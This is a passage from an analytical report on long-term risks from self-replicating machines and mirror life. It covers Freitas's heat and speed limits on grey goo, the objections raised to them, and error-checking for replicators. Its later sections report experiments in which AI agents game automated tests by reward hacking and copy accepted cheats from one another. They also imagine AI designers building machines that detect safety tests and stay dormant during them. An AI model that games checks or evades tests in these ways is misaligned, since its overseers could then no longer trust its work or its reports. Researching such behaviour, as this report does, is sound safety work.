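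Zhu (2025) disputes this assessment in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, arguing that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. His laboratory took nearly four years to synthesise one fragment of a mirror protein, about 470 amino acids long, and a bacterium has hundreds to thousands of different components. Zhu adds that some of the complex sugars in a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins or DNA do alone. He supports preventing the creation of dangerous organisms, but considers it premature to restrict basic research on mirror molecules. He proposes waiting until scientists first assemble an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, which he thinks would still leave time to make rules.

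Some evidence suggests that immune systems would have at least a partial defence against mirror microbes. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) note that the outer coat of the anthrax bacterium contains a substance made of mirror-form amino acids, and that a vaccine made with this substance produced antibodies against the coat. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist undetected, in which case other life may be able to cope with them, but they stress that they have no evidence of this. They still conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

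At a workshop in September 2025, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants disagreed about the threat, and nobody could answer basic questions such as whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, whether anything would eat them, or how quickly an immune system would respond. Researchers can test mirror molecules on animals and cells, but the surest experiment would require making a mirror organism, which many of them believe nobody should do. On present evidence, a global catastrophe is plausible but far from established.

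Much of the policy response to mirror life so far consists of recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. According to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, an account of a discussion at Stanford University, the US Congressional Research Service reviewed the call for a moratorium but did not endorse it. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no research group was known to be trying to create it. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years.

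Such estimates could change quickly if AI speeds up biology. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay written in response to the 2024 warning, estimated that mirror life was decades away, but explicitly left any acceleration from AI out of its estimate.

### Whether grey goo would need AI inside it

Some sceptics argue that grey goo is really an AI problem. To consume a planet, a replicator would have to find materials, identify them, process each in a different way, and redesign itself when a material ran out. It would also have to outwit the people trying to destroy it. All this seems to require intelligence. If so, mindless goo could do a lot of damage but could not wipe out humanity, and goo clever enough to do so would be a dangerous AI that also replicates.

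The argument is persuasive about a replicator that eats everything, but a replicator could be catastrophic without doing so. One that lived on carbon dioxide, water, sunlight and a few common minerals would have supplies over much of the Earth's surface, and if it spread far enough it could starve plants of carbon dioxide and cool the climate. A replicator also need not be intelligent to be dangerous. Plagues have killed millions of people, although no bacterium or virus can think. The intelligence can go into the design, as it does with a computer virus. A programmer has to understand a security flaw to write one, but the virus only repeats the steps it was given.

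A mindless replicator, unlike a thinking one, cannot invent a response to a defence that its designer failed to foresee. It might evolve one, as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. But a designer who used strict error-checking to prevent unwanted mutations would also prevent useful ones, so a weapon that worked against one copy would probably work against all of them. Mirror bacteria would have no such error-checking, and Adamala and colleagues expect them to evolve and diversify as they spread.

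The designer's abilities therefore matter more than the replicator's. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story in which a superintelligence takes over the world and then consumes it. An online supplement to the book, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, defends the story's technology, which includes artificial ribosomes, tiny molecular machines and ecophagy. It concedes that the particular inventions are speculative, but argues that a superintelligence would push its technology close to physical limits, whatever those turn out to be.

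If that is right, many of the practical obstacles to grey goo matter less. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about how many reactions a machine could perform reliably, and a superintelligence could search for such reactions far more thoroughly than human chemists have. It might still find that Smalley was right and few such reactions exist, since intelligence cannot make an impossible reaction possible. Even then, it could design replicators that work in water and, unlike evolution, change all their parts at once.

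A regime run by superintelligent AI would therefore be unwise to assume that bacteria are the most dangerous replicators possible, although nobody has shown that a replicator could eat almost anything. Even the best design would have to find energy and get rid of heat, and Freitas used these constraints to estimate how fast such machines could spread.

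## How fast grey goo could spread and how soon it would be noticed

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Robert Freitas estimated how strongly distance, scarce ingredients, energy needs and waste heat would slow replicators whose numbers could otherwise keep doubling. Ecophagy is his word for replicators consuming an ecosystem. His paper is still the only detailed calculation of its kind. Later work draws on it, including *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), which uses his limits on grey goo to examine how a planet ruined by it would look through a telescope.

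His best-known result is that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by about 4 °C, which he took to be roughly the smallest change that climate monitoring would detect immediately. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be detected sooner. The principle is sound, but the 20-month figure depends on assumptions that a capable designer could design around.

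### Speed, distance and ingredients

The smallest replicator that Freitas thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and two arms, and would copy itself in about 100 seconds. Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut this to one second, but he considered that probably unachievable. Faster arms would heat the machine, and heat increases errors. A tiny force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature would do so 16% of the time at about 730 °C.

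He put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which about 23% is carbon. Replicators built mainly of carbon could therefore reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. Starting from one machine, this would take 109 doublings, or three hours at 100 seconds each. Current estimates of the mass of living things are about half as large, which would remove only one doubling but halve the times that depend on heat.

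Distance is a bigger obstacle for an accidental release than for an attack. A microscopic machine drifting on the wind travels at about 10 metres per second, so it needs 23 days to get halfway round the world. The time needed to spread worldwide is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of release sites, so it falls to about six hours with 10,000 evenly spaced sites and 40 minutes with a million. An attacker could largely remove this limit by using aircraft to distribute replicators in advance.

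A shortage of some elements could also slow replicators down. The nanomachine designs that Freitas examined contained 4% to 8% sulphur, but living things contain only about 0.2%. A replicator built to those designs would have to process so much living matter to collect its sulphur that copying would take 19 to 41 times as long. At worst, a copying time of 100 seconds would become more than an hour. Nitrogen and phosphorus might cause smaller delays. A designer could avoid most of the delay by choosing different materials.

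Finally, ecosystems grow back. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth. Regrowth would defeat only very slow replicators, and none of the other limits would stop a well-prepared attack from finishing within hours, though heat is the main obstacle.

### Why faster replicators run hotter

Machines that build things waste energy as heat. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of finished product, about as much as burning three litres of petrol releases. Turning 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter into replicators at that rate would release 5 × 10²³ joules.

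The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. If *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), the replicators' heat output in watts can be at most

2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷

The first term is what the Earth radiates and the second is what it absorbs from the Sun. Without replicators the two are equal at 281 K, or 8 °C. The real average is several degrees higher because of the greenhouse effect, which the formula leaves out. At 285 K, four degrees warmer, the replicators can release 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which matches the published figure.

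If the replicators finished sooner, they would release the same heat in less time, so the surface would have to be hotter to radiate it away. The table applies the formula to three levels of efficiency.

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C warmer) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C (19 °C warmer) | 4 months | 11 days | 3 hours |
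| 100 °C | 16 days | 38 hours | 23 minutes |

Replicators that ate too quickly would burn their food, because they would be sitting on leaves and soil, and air conducts heat badly. Burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules. That heat would warm the oceans and the land by only about 0.01 °C if it spread evenly through them, but Freitas calculated that it would raise the temperature of the replicators and their food by about 5,000 °C if it stayed in them.

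The 20-month estimate is nevertheless too long by the paper's own figures. The calculation assumes 100 MJ is needed for every kilogram of living matter, but only about 23% of that matter can become replicators. The total is also five times the energy that burning all living matter would supply. Correcting either point reduces the total to about 10²³ joules and the time to about four months. Because the heat limit keeps production steady, the replicators would consume the first tenth of the biosphere in less than two weeks.

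A very slow attack might not warm the Earth noticeably. Replicators that consumed 0.4% of living matter a year, at 100 MJ per kilogram, would warm it by less than 0.03 °C. They would finish in about 250 years, which is a short time for a regime meant to last a billion. Freitas accepted that people would have to find such replicators by taking samples.

### Replicators in the sea, in the air and on rock

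Replicators could also grow on something other than living matter and attack the biosphere later. Freitas examined three versions of this, along with replicators designed purely to destroy.

| Type | Materials and energy | Speed | When people could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey plankton | Methane beneath the seabed and carbon dioxide dissolved in seawater | One copy every 1,000 seconds in the paper's example | At about 20,000 tons worldwide, from warmer water near the seabed |
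| Grey dust | Air and sunlight | Blocks all sunlight after 2.0 days | At 1% dimming, after 1.85 days; much earlier with very good dust monitors |
| Grey lichen | Silicon, aluminium, iron and other elements in rock, with sunlight for power | Equals the mass of all living things after 2.6 years | By regular sampling of soil and rock; no threshold given |
| Malicious replicators | Whatever is nearby, during a hidden growth phase | About 40 grams could kill a person in one second | At one milligram in a human body or a redwood tree, if microscopic machines patrol the cells |

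The seabed threshold looks too optimistic. The paper assumes that people would notice if the water near the seabed warmed by 1 °C over a depth of 100 metres, and that a heat flow of 0.005 watts per square metre would cause this warming. The heat flow figure applies to perfectly still water. The paper also gives the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior as 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times as much, so the replicators' heat would be hard to distinguish from the background. Even a threshold ten times higher would be only about four billionths of the carbon in and beneath the sea, and a population doubling every 1,000 seconds would cross it less than an hour after crossing the lower one.

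Grey dust leaves the least time to react. Each machine would consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and most of it would be a graphite shield against ultraviolet light. It would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Growth would stop accelerating once the machines had filled the sky and shaded one another, but only three and a half hours would pass between 1% dimming and complete darkness. A monitor that could detect the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final mass would extend the warning to about 14 hours.

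The computer scientist Hal Finney, who discussed the paper on a mailing list in May 2000, called grey dust "an amazingly virulent threat." But he doubted that anyone could build a replicator from those four elements, because most large nanomachine designs used others. The two-day timetable also ignores the time that dust needs to spread, about three weeks from a single release. Only an attacker who had already scattered the machines around the world could darken the whole sky in two days.

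Grey lichen would have to run on sunlight because most rock contains little chemical energy, so it would spread much more slowly. It would also be hard to detect by its heat, because sunlight that strikes bare rock turns into heat anyway and using the light first would change the temperature very little. The estimate of 2.6 years assumes that the machines cover all the land on Earth and need 100 MJ per kilogram. At 10 MJ per kilogram, they would take about three months.

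Malicious replicators would multiply in secret, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. To estimate how early a defender must find them, Freitas imagined machines that kill a person by drilling through tissue. It would take about five trillion of them to kill in one second. If monitoring machines in the body could detect one milligram of intruders, or about 100 million, an attack just below that threshold would take some 60 years to kill. That estimate applies only to drilling, and a milligram of machines that made a poison could do far more damage.

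### Finney's objections

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the paper for putting numbers into a vague debate but rejected its conclusion that people could deal with the problem. He also argued that the 20-month attack makes no sense, because the replicators slow down to avoid detection while eating the whole biosphere, and people would notice the loss of New York before they detected a rise in temperature. Robert Bradbury (2000), who had commented on drafts of the paper, agreed but replied that its purpose was to set limits. The 20 months is best read as a limit on speed, not a forecast of when anyone would notice.

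A more damaging objection concerns the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Finney pointed out that Drexler's estimate was for systems in which saving energy is not a priority, but a replicator trying to stay hidden would have every reason to save energy. He added that plants already do better, at 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. That comparison fails because 38 MJ is about the energy plants store in each kilogram of carbon they fix, not the energy they waste.

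Measurements of bacteria provide better evidence, and they support him. The figures in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) imply that *E. coli* growing at full speed in a rich broth releases about 5 MJ of heat per kilogram of new dry cells. *Biocalorimetry for the biotechnological use of natural and synthetic macromolecules* gives a typical heat output for a growing cell, which works out at about 3 MJ per kilogram if the cell divides every 20 minutes. *Quantifying the metabolic heat from aerobic methanotrophs* (Herzyk, Gomez-Borraz and colleagues, 2026) reports 58 to 146 MJ per kilogram for two species of methane-eating bacteria, far above any earlier measurements for microbes that use oxygen. So 100 MJ per kilogram is possible for a living replicator, but it is close to the highest heat output recorded.

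Bradbury defended the high figure by arguing that faster replication takes more energy. He thought replicators that grew faster than living things would have to move molecules around by force, whereas cells mostly let them drift. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient. *E. coli* is a partial counterexample, because it uses little energy and doubles in 20 minutes, almost as fast as Drexler's replicator. But it needs so little energy only because the broth it grows in contains ready-made amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A replicator that had to break down wood or make diamond would need more. If a replicator did need only 5 MJ per kilogram, it could convert all the carbon in the biosphere within the 4 °C limit in about a week.

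Physics may not set a useful minimum either. England derived a lower bound on the heat that a replicator must release, based on how fast it grows and how long its parts last, and found that *E. coli* releases less than three times that amount. But Kolchinsky (2024) argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that no such universal bound can exist. England's derivation treats decay as replication running backwards, with a bacterium turning back into exactly the food it was made from. Real replicators break down into other waste products by a separate process, so their decay rate does not constrain how much heat they must release when they grow. Even if the bound holds, it is far below 100 MJ per kilogram for a replicator like *E. coli*.

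The next day Finney described a more dangerous attack. Over many months, somebody spreads billions or trillions of dormant replicators, disguised as dust, through the air. Then the replicators all start copying themselves every 100 seconds. When their heat output reaches the 10¹⁶ watts that corresponds to 4 °C of warming, they weigh about 10¹⁰ kg, or two millionths of all living matter. Finney calculated that after six or seven more doublings they would release enough heat to keep the Earth at the boiling point of water. The formula above gives about five doublings, or just under nine minutes.

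The timing is therefore roughly right, but the planet would not boil. The atmosphere takes time to heat, and all the energy in living matter would warm the air by only about 20 °C. Forests in contact with the replicators would burn long before the oceans warmed noticeably. The same delay undermines the 4 °C threshold. An attack this fast would be almost over before the average temperature rose, so only instruments that could detect the hot spots would provide any warning.

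Bradbury replied that the replicators could not all grow at the same rate, because deserts, ice sheets and the deep sea contain too little food. Fast growth would show up as local hot spots, which weapons on the ground or in space could destroy. He also wanted a worldwide network of instruments to test air and water for the chemical by-products of replication. Finney answered that an attacker could concentrate the seeds where food was plentiful, and that nobody could destroy billions of hot spots one by one. Finney's argument is stronger, because uneven food would protect deserts and ice sheets but not forests and farmland. Chemical monitoring could give earlier warning of a slow attack, but if the replicators doubled every 100 seconds, an instrument a thousand times more sensitive would add only about 17 minutes of warning.

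Finney also thought the two sides were mismatched, because the paper's defenders have machines that inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year, while its attackers waste more energy than a plant. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) agreed. Bradbury conceded that the paper should have compared attackers and defenders at the same stage of development, whether early or advanced. Freitas and Merkle later described the paper's conclusion more cautiously, saying that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

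### What a superintelligent designer could change

Eugene Leitl (2000) expected the replicators to spread quietly at first, so relying on hot spots to detect them would not be safe. Bradbury agreed that the crucial question was whether they had evolved naturally or been designed to evade detection. Replicators designed by a superintelligence would presumably be hard to detect.

The essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* describes a two-stage attack of this kind. For several weeks the replicators spread through the biosphere, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. Each one then multiplies in place, and about 50 doublings over 90 minutes are enough to consume everything.

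The first stage would be extremely hard to detect. About one kilogram of carbon, one part in a thousand trillion of the carbon in living things, would be enough to make a few thousand of the smallest replicators for every square metre of the world's land. The top five centimetres of soil in each square metre hold more than a trillion microbes. The replicators would give off negligible heat while dormant. To act together, they would need only a signal to start or a clock that stayed accurate to within a few minutes over several weeks.

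Heat limits how fast the second stage can go. Even at 5 MJ per kilogram, converting the carbon in 90 minutes would release enough heat to bring living matter to boiling point and evaporate about half its water. At Drexler's theoretical minimum of 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the temperature would rise by only about 7 °C. That minimum assumes that almost every step could run in reverse with hardly any energy loss, and Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. A superintelligence might find one, but such a design may not exist.

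An attacker that wanted only to destroy would not need such efficiency, because overheating a forest kills it just as surely as consuming it. The heat limit therefore restricts how quickly replicators can turn the world into copies of themselves much more than how quickly they can ruin it.

Replicators could also attack a regime while leaving most living things alone. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that ate one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber, asphalt, textiles or the insulation on electrical wiring. He estimated that the world's roads contain about 3 × 10¹³ kg of asphalt, less than 1% of the mass of living things. At 100 MJ per kilogram, replicators could convert all of it in three and a half days without exceeding the 4 °C limit. A replicator that ate only plastic insulation might bring down a regime whose power lines and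 computers depended on it.

No designer could remove the limits set by physics. Living matter contains a fixed amount of carbon and energy, the Sun delivers a fixed amount of power to each square metre, and waste heat has to go somewhere. The 100 seconds per copy, the 100 MJ per kilogram, the need for sulphur, the choice of food and the number of release sites depend on the particular design or plan. Changing them could shorten an attack from months to days, or to minutes if the attacker was willing to burn whatever the replicators could not eat. An attacker could not change the wind speed, but could avoid relying on the wind by spreading the replicators beforehand. That preparation would take weeks or months, and it might be the only part of the attack slow enough for a regime to interrupt.

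## How replicators could arise inside the regime

Freitas and Finney calculated what replicators could do once somebody had built and released them. Inside a regime's territory, dangerous replicators could come from an accident, a mutation in machines that copy themselves, a deliberate release, or a failure among the machines that enforce the regime's decisions. Good engineering could make accidents and mutations very unlikely, but it would help much less against deliberate release or against enforcers that go wrong while all their parts work properly.

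### Accidents

*Safe exponential manufacturing*, Drexler's 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, gives a strong reason to think that grey goo would not arise by accident. Its main point, quoted by Freitas (2006) in *Molecular Manufacturing*, is that a factory for molecular products does not need to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Someone could still build a free-living replicator, but only "with great difficulty and little incentive."

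Freitas also quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose list of the abilities grey goo would need closely resembles a list of what bacteria can do. The tiny fabricators in a factory would have only one of these abilities, building parts, and would stop working if unplugged. The Center concluded that this kind of manufacturing carries no risk of creating grey goo by accident.

"No risk at all" is a strong claim, but the argument is convincing for factories. An accident that lets a robot out of a factory is very unlikely to also give it all the complicated abilities that its designers left out, such as smelting its own steel.

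A dangerous accident therefore requires somebody to have already built a free-living replicator, and a regime might have good reasons to build one. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) describes how a civilisation might develop one in small steps. It first builds a moon base with remote-controlled machines, then develops machines that mine asteroids by themselves, and later machines that turn the ore into spare parts. A machine that can build telescopes and power stations on a distant asteroid can also build a copy of itself if it has the right blueprint. Such a machine is designed to use natural resources, because shipping everything from home would be too expensive. It could work very well on the Moon, though it might work badly in a forest.

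A regime might also grow small amounts of grey goo to test its weapons, and some of it could escape, as pathogens sometimes escape from the laboratories that study them. The foot-and-mouth virus that infected British farms in 2007 came from a site where scientists were working on the disease.

Under the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines recommend broadcast and vitamin architectures, termination dates for machines, and records that make every copy traceable. If Phoenix and Drexler are right, a regime could follow these rules on Earth without giving up much. In space it would have to make exceptions or do without replicating mines and probes.

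### Copying errors

A safe replicator might also become dangerous by mutation, but the whole line dies out if the rate of copying errors passes a critical threshold. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) traces this idea to a 1971 result by the chemist Manfred Eigen.

Suppose each machine makes two copies and then wears out, and a single wrong bit in the blueprint ruins a copy. If the blueprint has *L* bits and each goes wrong with a small probability *u*, the chance of a perfect copy is about e^(−uL). The line can last only if 2e^(−uL) is greater than 1, so *uL* must be less than the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. For a billion-bit blueprint, the chance of an error in each bit would therefore have to be less than about seven in ten billion.

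Occasional copying errors are more worrying for a regime than frequent ones, because replicators that make them can survive and evolve, as bacteria do. Digital machines can avoid this by checking their blueprints before they start. The designers use a formula to turn the original blueprint into a 256-bit number, which would be different if even one bit of the blueprint changed. Each new machine applies the formula to its own copy and starts only if it gets the same number.

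A randomly altered blueprint has one chance in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, of passing this check. Turning the whole Earth into machines of 10⁻¹⁵ kg each would produce about 6 × 10³⁹ copies. Even if every copy had an altered blueprint, the chance that any would pass is about 5 × 10⁻³⁸. If that population copied itself again every 1,000 seconds for a billion years, the chance would still be about 2 × 10⁻²⁴.

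Checks of this kind came up decades ago in a debate about interstellar probes. Carl Sagan and William Newman feared that a mutant probe might turn the galaxy into copies of itself. According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, the physicist Frank Tipler had already pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, could build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Wiley thought a simple check might be enough to make every mutant stillborn. He also noted that sending one probe to every star in the Galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copyings, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

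That is reassuring about large probes but not about microscopic machines, since making just ten kilograms of the machines in the example would take 10¹⁶ replications. The machines would need to copy themselves far more reliably than cells do.

The tiny probabilities above also assume that the checking hardware works. Suppose one copy in a billion has an altered blueprint, and one checker in 10¹⁵ is stuck and accepts anything. Both faults would occur together about once in 10²⁴ copies, or once in a population weighing a million tons. The mutant's offspring would have the same altered blueprint but working checkers, so its line would usually end with them. It would continue only if the alteration also disabled the checker. If one alteration in a million did so, a lasting line of mutants would become likely in a population of about a trillion tons. These figures are invented, but any realistic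 rate of hardware faults would matter far more than the 10⁻⁷⁷.

Three independent checkers in each machine would make the coincidence 10³⁰ times rarer. The Foresight guidelines suggest another solution, which is to encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. A mutant with a broken checker would then have no usable instructions.

None of this would catch a mistake in the original design. If the designers failed to notice that their machine could digest a common plastic, every copy would inherit the mistake and pass the check. A saboteur could also change the blueprint and calculate a new number to match. A digital signature would make this harder, because only someone with a secret key can produce a valid one. The regime would then have to protect the key from its own officials and AI systems.

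A limit on copying would help with design mistakes. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) compares this to the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal human cell can divide. Suppose a machine and its copy both add one to their counters each time they replicate, and stop at 40. A single escaped machine could then produce at most about a trillion machines, weighing about a gram in total. The counter must not fail, though, as the limit on cell division usually has in cancer cells.

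### Worn tools and predatory mutants

Even if a replicator's blueprint stays perfect, the tools it uses to build copies may get worse. Kowald thinks this could explain why nobody has found an alien probe in the solar system. Living cells face the same problem, because ribosomes help to make new ribosomes, and inaccurate ones may produce even less accurate ones. Mathematical models from the 1970s showed that the error rate settles down if accuracy is above a critical level, as it normally is in living cells. If accuracy falls below that level, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins.

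In Kowald's model, each generation of probes works only 95% as well as the one before. Building a probe takes 500 years at first and longer as quality falls, and it becomes impossible after 45 generations, when quality drops below 10%. The probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light between stars five light years apart. They explore the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000 years, and they never get beyond 225 light years.

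A decline like this would stop grey goo very early. If each microscopic machine made two copies and then wore out, the 45th generation would consist of about 35 trillion machines weighing 35 grams in total.

But the 5% loss is an assumption, and any constant loss would eventually lead to collapse. Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes that never declined. He argues that they would have no reason to, because they would live for a few thousand years at most and would prefer probes that replicated quickly, even if the line later failed far from home. A regime that planned for millions of years would have a reason to build probes that never declined.

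Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes can make replication arbitrarily accurate. This answers only part of the objection, because codes protect information and Kowald was writing about tools. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* makes the same distinction and recommends precise measurement, feedback control and quality testing for physical errors. A machine could, for example, measure its parts against the unchanging wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom. Machines built atom by atom might have less trouble, since an atom is either in the right place or not, while a gear can be very slightly too big. Given these possibilities, and since bacteria have been copying themselves for more than three billion years, a regime should not count on accumulated copying errors to end an outbreak.

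Mutants might also limit the damage by eating one another. Forgan (2019) simulated this on a network of 500 stars in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*. At each star, "prey" probes multiplied by using raw materials, up to a limit of 20,000 in the standard version. "Predator" probes multiplied only by consuming prey, and both kinds travelled to neighbouring stars. Their numbers rose and fell in cycles of about nine million years before settling. For an isolated star, Forgan's equations give a final population of about 1,000 prey, a twentieth of the limit. When prey multiplied faster at some stars than at others, the total kept oscillating, but large numbers of prey still survived.

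Forgan assumed that the predators starve without prey. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) considered this unrealistic, because a mutation that made a probe eat other probes would probably not stop it from using raw materials. In their version, the predators multiply with or without prey, drive the original probes to extinction and spread about as fast as the originals would have. This would be worse for a regime than Forgan's result, because the regime would lose its own probes in distant star systems to mutants that no longer obeyed it.

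Chen and colleagues also advise against a built-in code that disables probes after too much mutation. They fear that linking a probe's ability to feed with its ability to recognise its own kind might produce predators that ate only the original probes and stopped the probe population from growing exponentially. Their advice is for someone who wants probes to spread as widely as possible, but a regime afraid of runaway replicators might welcome predators that starved after eating all the original probes.

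Ellery thinks predators are unlikely to evolve at all, because a random mutation usually breaks a machine and probes could fill the Galaxy in only about 24 generations. But a regime would also have to replace its machines as they wore out, and doing so once a century for a billion years would take ten million generations. The 256-bit check could easily handle that many, but the hardware that performs it would have to stay reliable the whole time.

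### Deliberate release

Freitas considered abuse a greater danger than accidents, since engineers generally try to make their products reliable. He also pointed out that a safe version of a technology does not prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. So even if Phoenix and Drexler are right that factories don't need grey goo, someone could still try to build it deliberately.

Grey goo could be useful for blackmail, and some people might release it for the challenge, as they do with computer viruses. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought that it had essentially no military or commercial value and only limited value to terrorists. Freitas retells a journalist's visit to an Austrian programmer who had put a free virus generator online. The journalist chose a name for his virus and what it should destroy, and the program produced it at once. Skilled virus writers often publish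 their work without releasing it, and less skilled people then spread it. The person who releases a replicator may likewise barely understand how it works. If a regime gave everyone access to superintelligent AI that would design whatever they asked for, millions of people might be able to obtain a replicator.

Freitas opposed a ban on all research into molecular manufacturing. He expected such a ban to fail, and to slow the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences. He proposed banning only the most dangerous kinds, such as work on replicators that forage for themselves. A regime without rivals could enforce a complete ban much more easily than the governments of 2006 could have, but the ban would still weaken its defences against a replicator that somebody built in secret.

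The hazard from deliberate release depends on how many people or AI systems could carry one out, how often they try, and how often they succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, and the regime stops 999 attempts out of 1,000. If every successful release brings the regime down, the hazard is one in a million a year, and the regime has a 90% chance of lasting about 105,000 years. To have the same chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to reduce this hazard by a factor of nearly 10,000, for example by allowing only ten people or systems the necessary access and stopping all but one attempt in 100,000.

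Forethought suggests that preventing weapons capable of worldwide destruction might require extensive surveillance, but adds that any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to deal with such weapons. Surveillance might well keep ordinary inhabitants away from dangerous designs. It would be harder to keep those designs from the AI systems doing the surveillance, because they would need information about the designs to recognise them.

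### Failure among the regime's own machines

A regime's enforcers would have access to its factories and weapons, and a defence system might turn on its makers. Forethought considers whether something like a computer virus could spread among the enforcers. It argues that a regime could prevent designed viruses by stopping anyone from writing them. A virus could also arise by chance, as biological viruses did, but evolution needs copying errors, which digital error correction could make extremely rare.

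This protection requires fairly little extra hardware for computers. With majority voting, the number of machines needed for each step of a calculation grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only doubles the number of machines needed for each one. Some variation would remain, because AI systems do different jobs and learn different things, but Forethought thinks resets, tests and supervision could limit it and reveal a bug that was spreading.

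Forethought also acknowledges that error correction only guarantees that computers store data and run programs correctly. An AI might still start to behave differently because of something it read, without any error in the hardware. If other systems read its work, the new behaviour could spread to them.

An experiment has shown this happening among present-day AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, forbade them to tailor their code to the test, and told them to report any task they could not complete.

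Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of those with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

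That comparison alone does not prove that the neighbours were the cause, because apart from the planted cheaters, Vaid did not decide which agents would cheat. But other experiments in the study changed only what the agents saw. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, adding one cheat that the automated check had accepted raised cheating from 9% to 86%. Rejecting the cheats did not fully prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

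The agents' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, never changed, so a 256-bit check on every agent would have found nothing wrong. A majority vote among agents that had seen an accepted cheat would not have helped either, because for most of the models tested, the majority of those agents cheated.

Resets worked much better. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. This supports Forethought's advice to reset systems often, although a reset agent might still start cheating again if it saw the same bad example.

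The results may not apply to a future regime's enforcers. Every task was a programming problem that an agent could pass only by cheating, and the study did not test whether agents would copy anything as serious as releasing a replicator. The models also behaved differently from one another, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A superintelligent enforcer might be just as reliable, or might be better at finding loopholes. A regime that tested its enforcers one at a time could still miss a failure that appears only when they see one another's work.

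Similar behaviour has appeared outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident involving a shared message board, in which OpenAI agents used exploits suggested by other agents. The foundation considers it unclear how strongly the behaviour spread, because agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. It knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

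Cheating of this kind could lead to grey goo if a regime relied on automated safety tests. Suppose AI systems design the regime's mining machines, and the regime approves only machines that fail to replicate in a soil sample. A designer could cheat by making a machine that detects the sample and stays dormant in it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. Other designers might see the approved design and copy the trick. The regime would then have many kinds of free-living replicator, all with perfect blueprints and valid signatures.

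An honest designer might give a warning, but its timing would matter. In Vaid's teams, 20% of agents cheated when the warning came before the cheat had been accepted or rejected, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the automated check had accepted it.

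## Defending a planet against replicators

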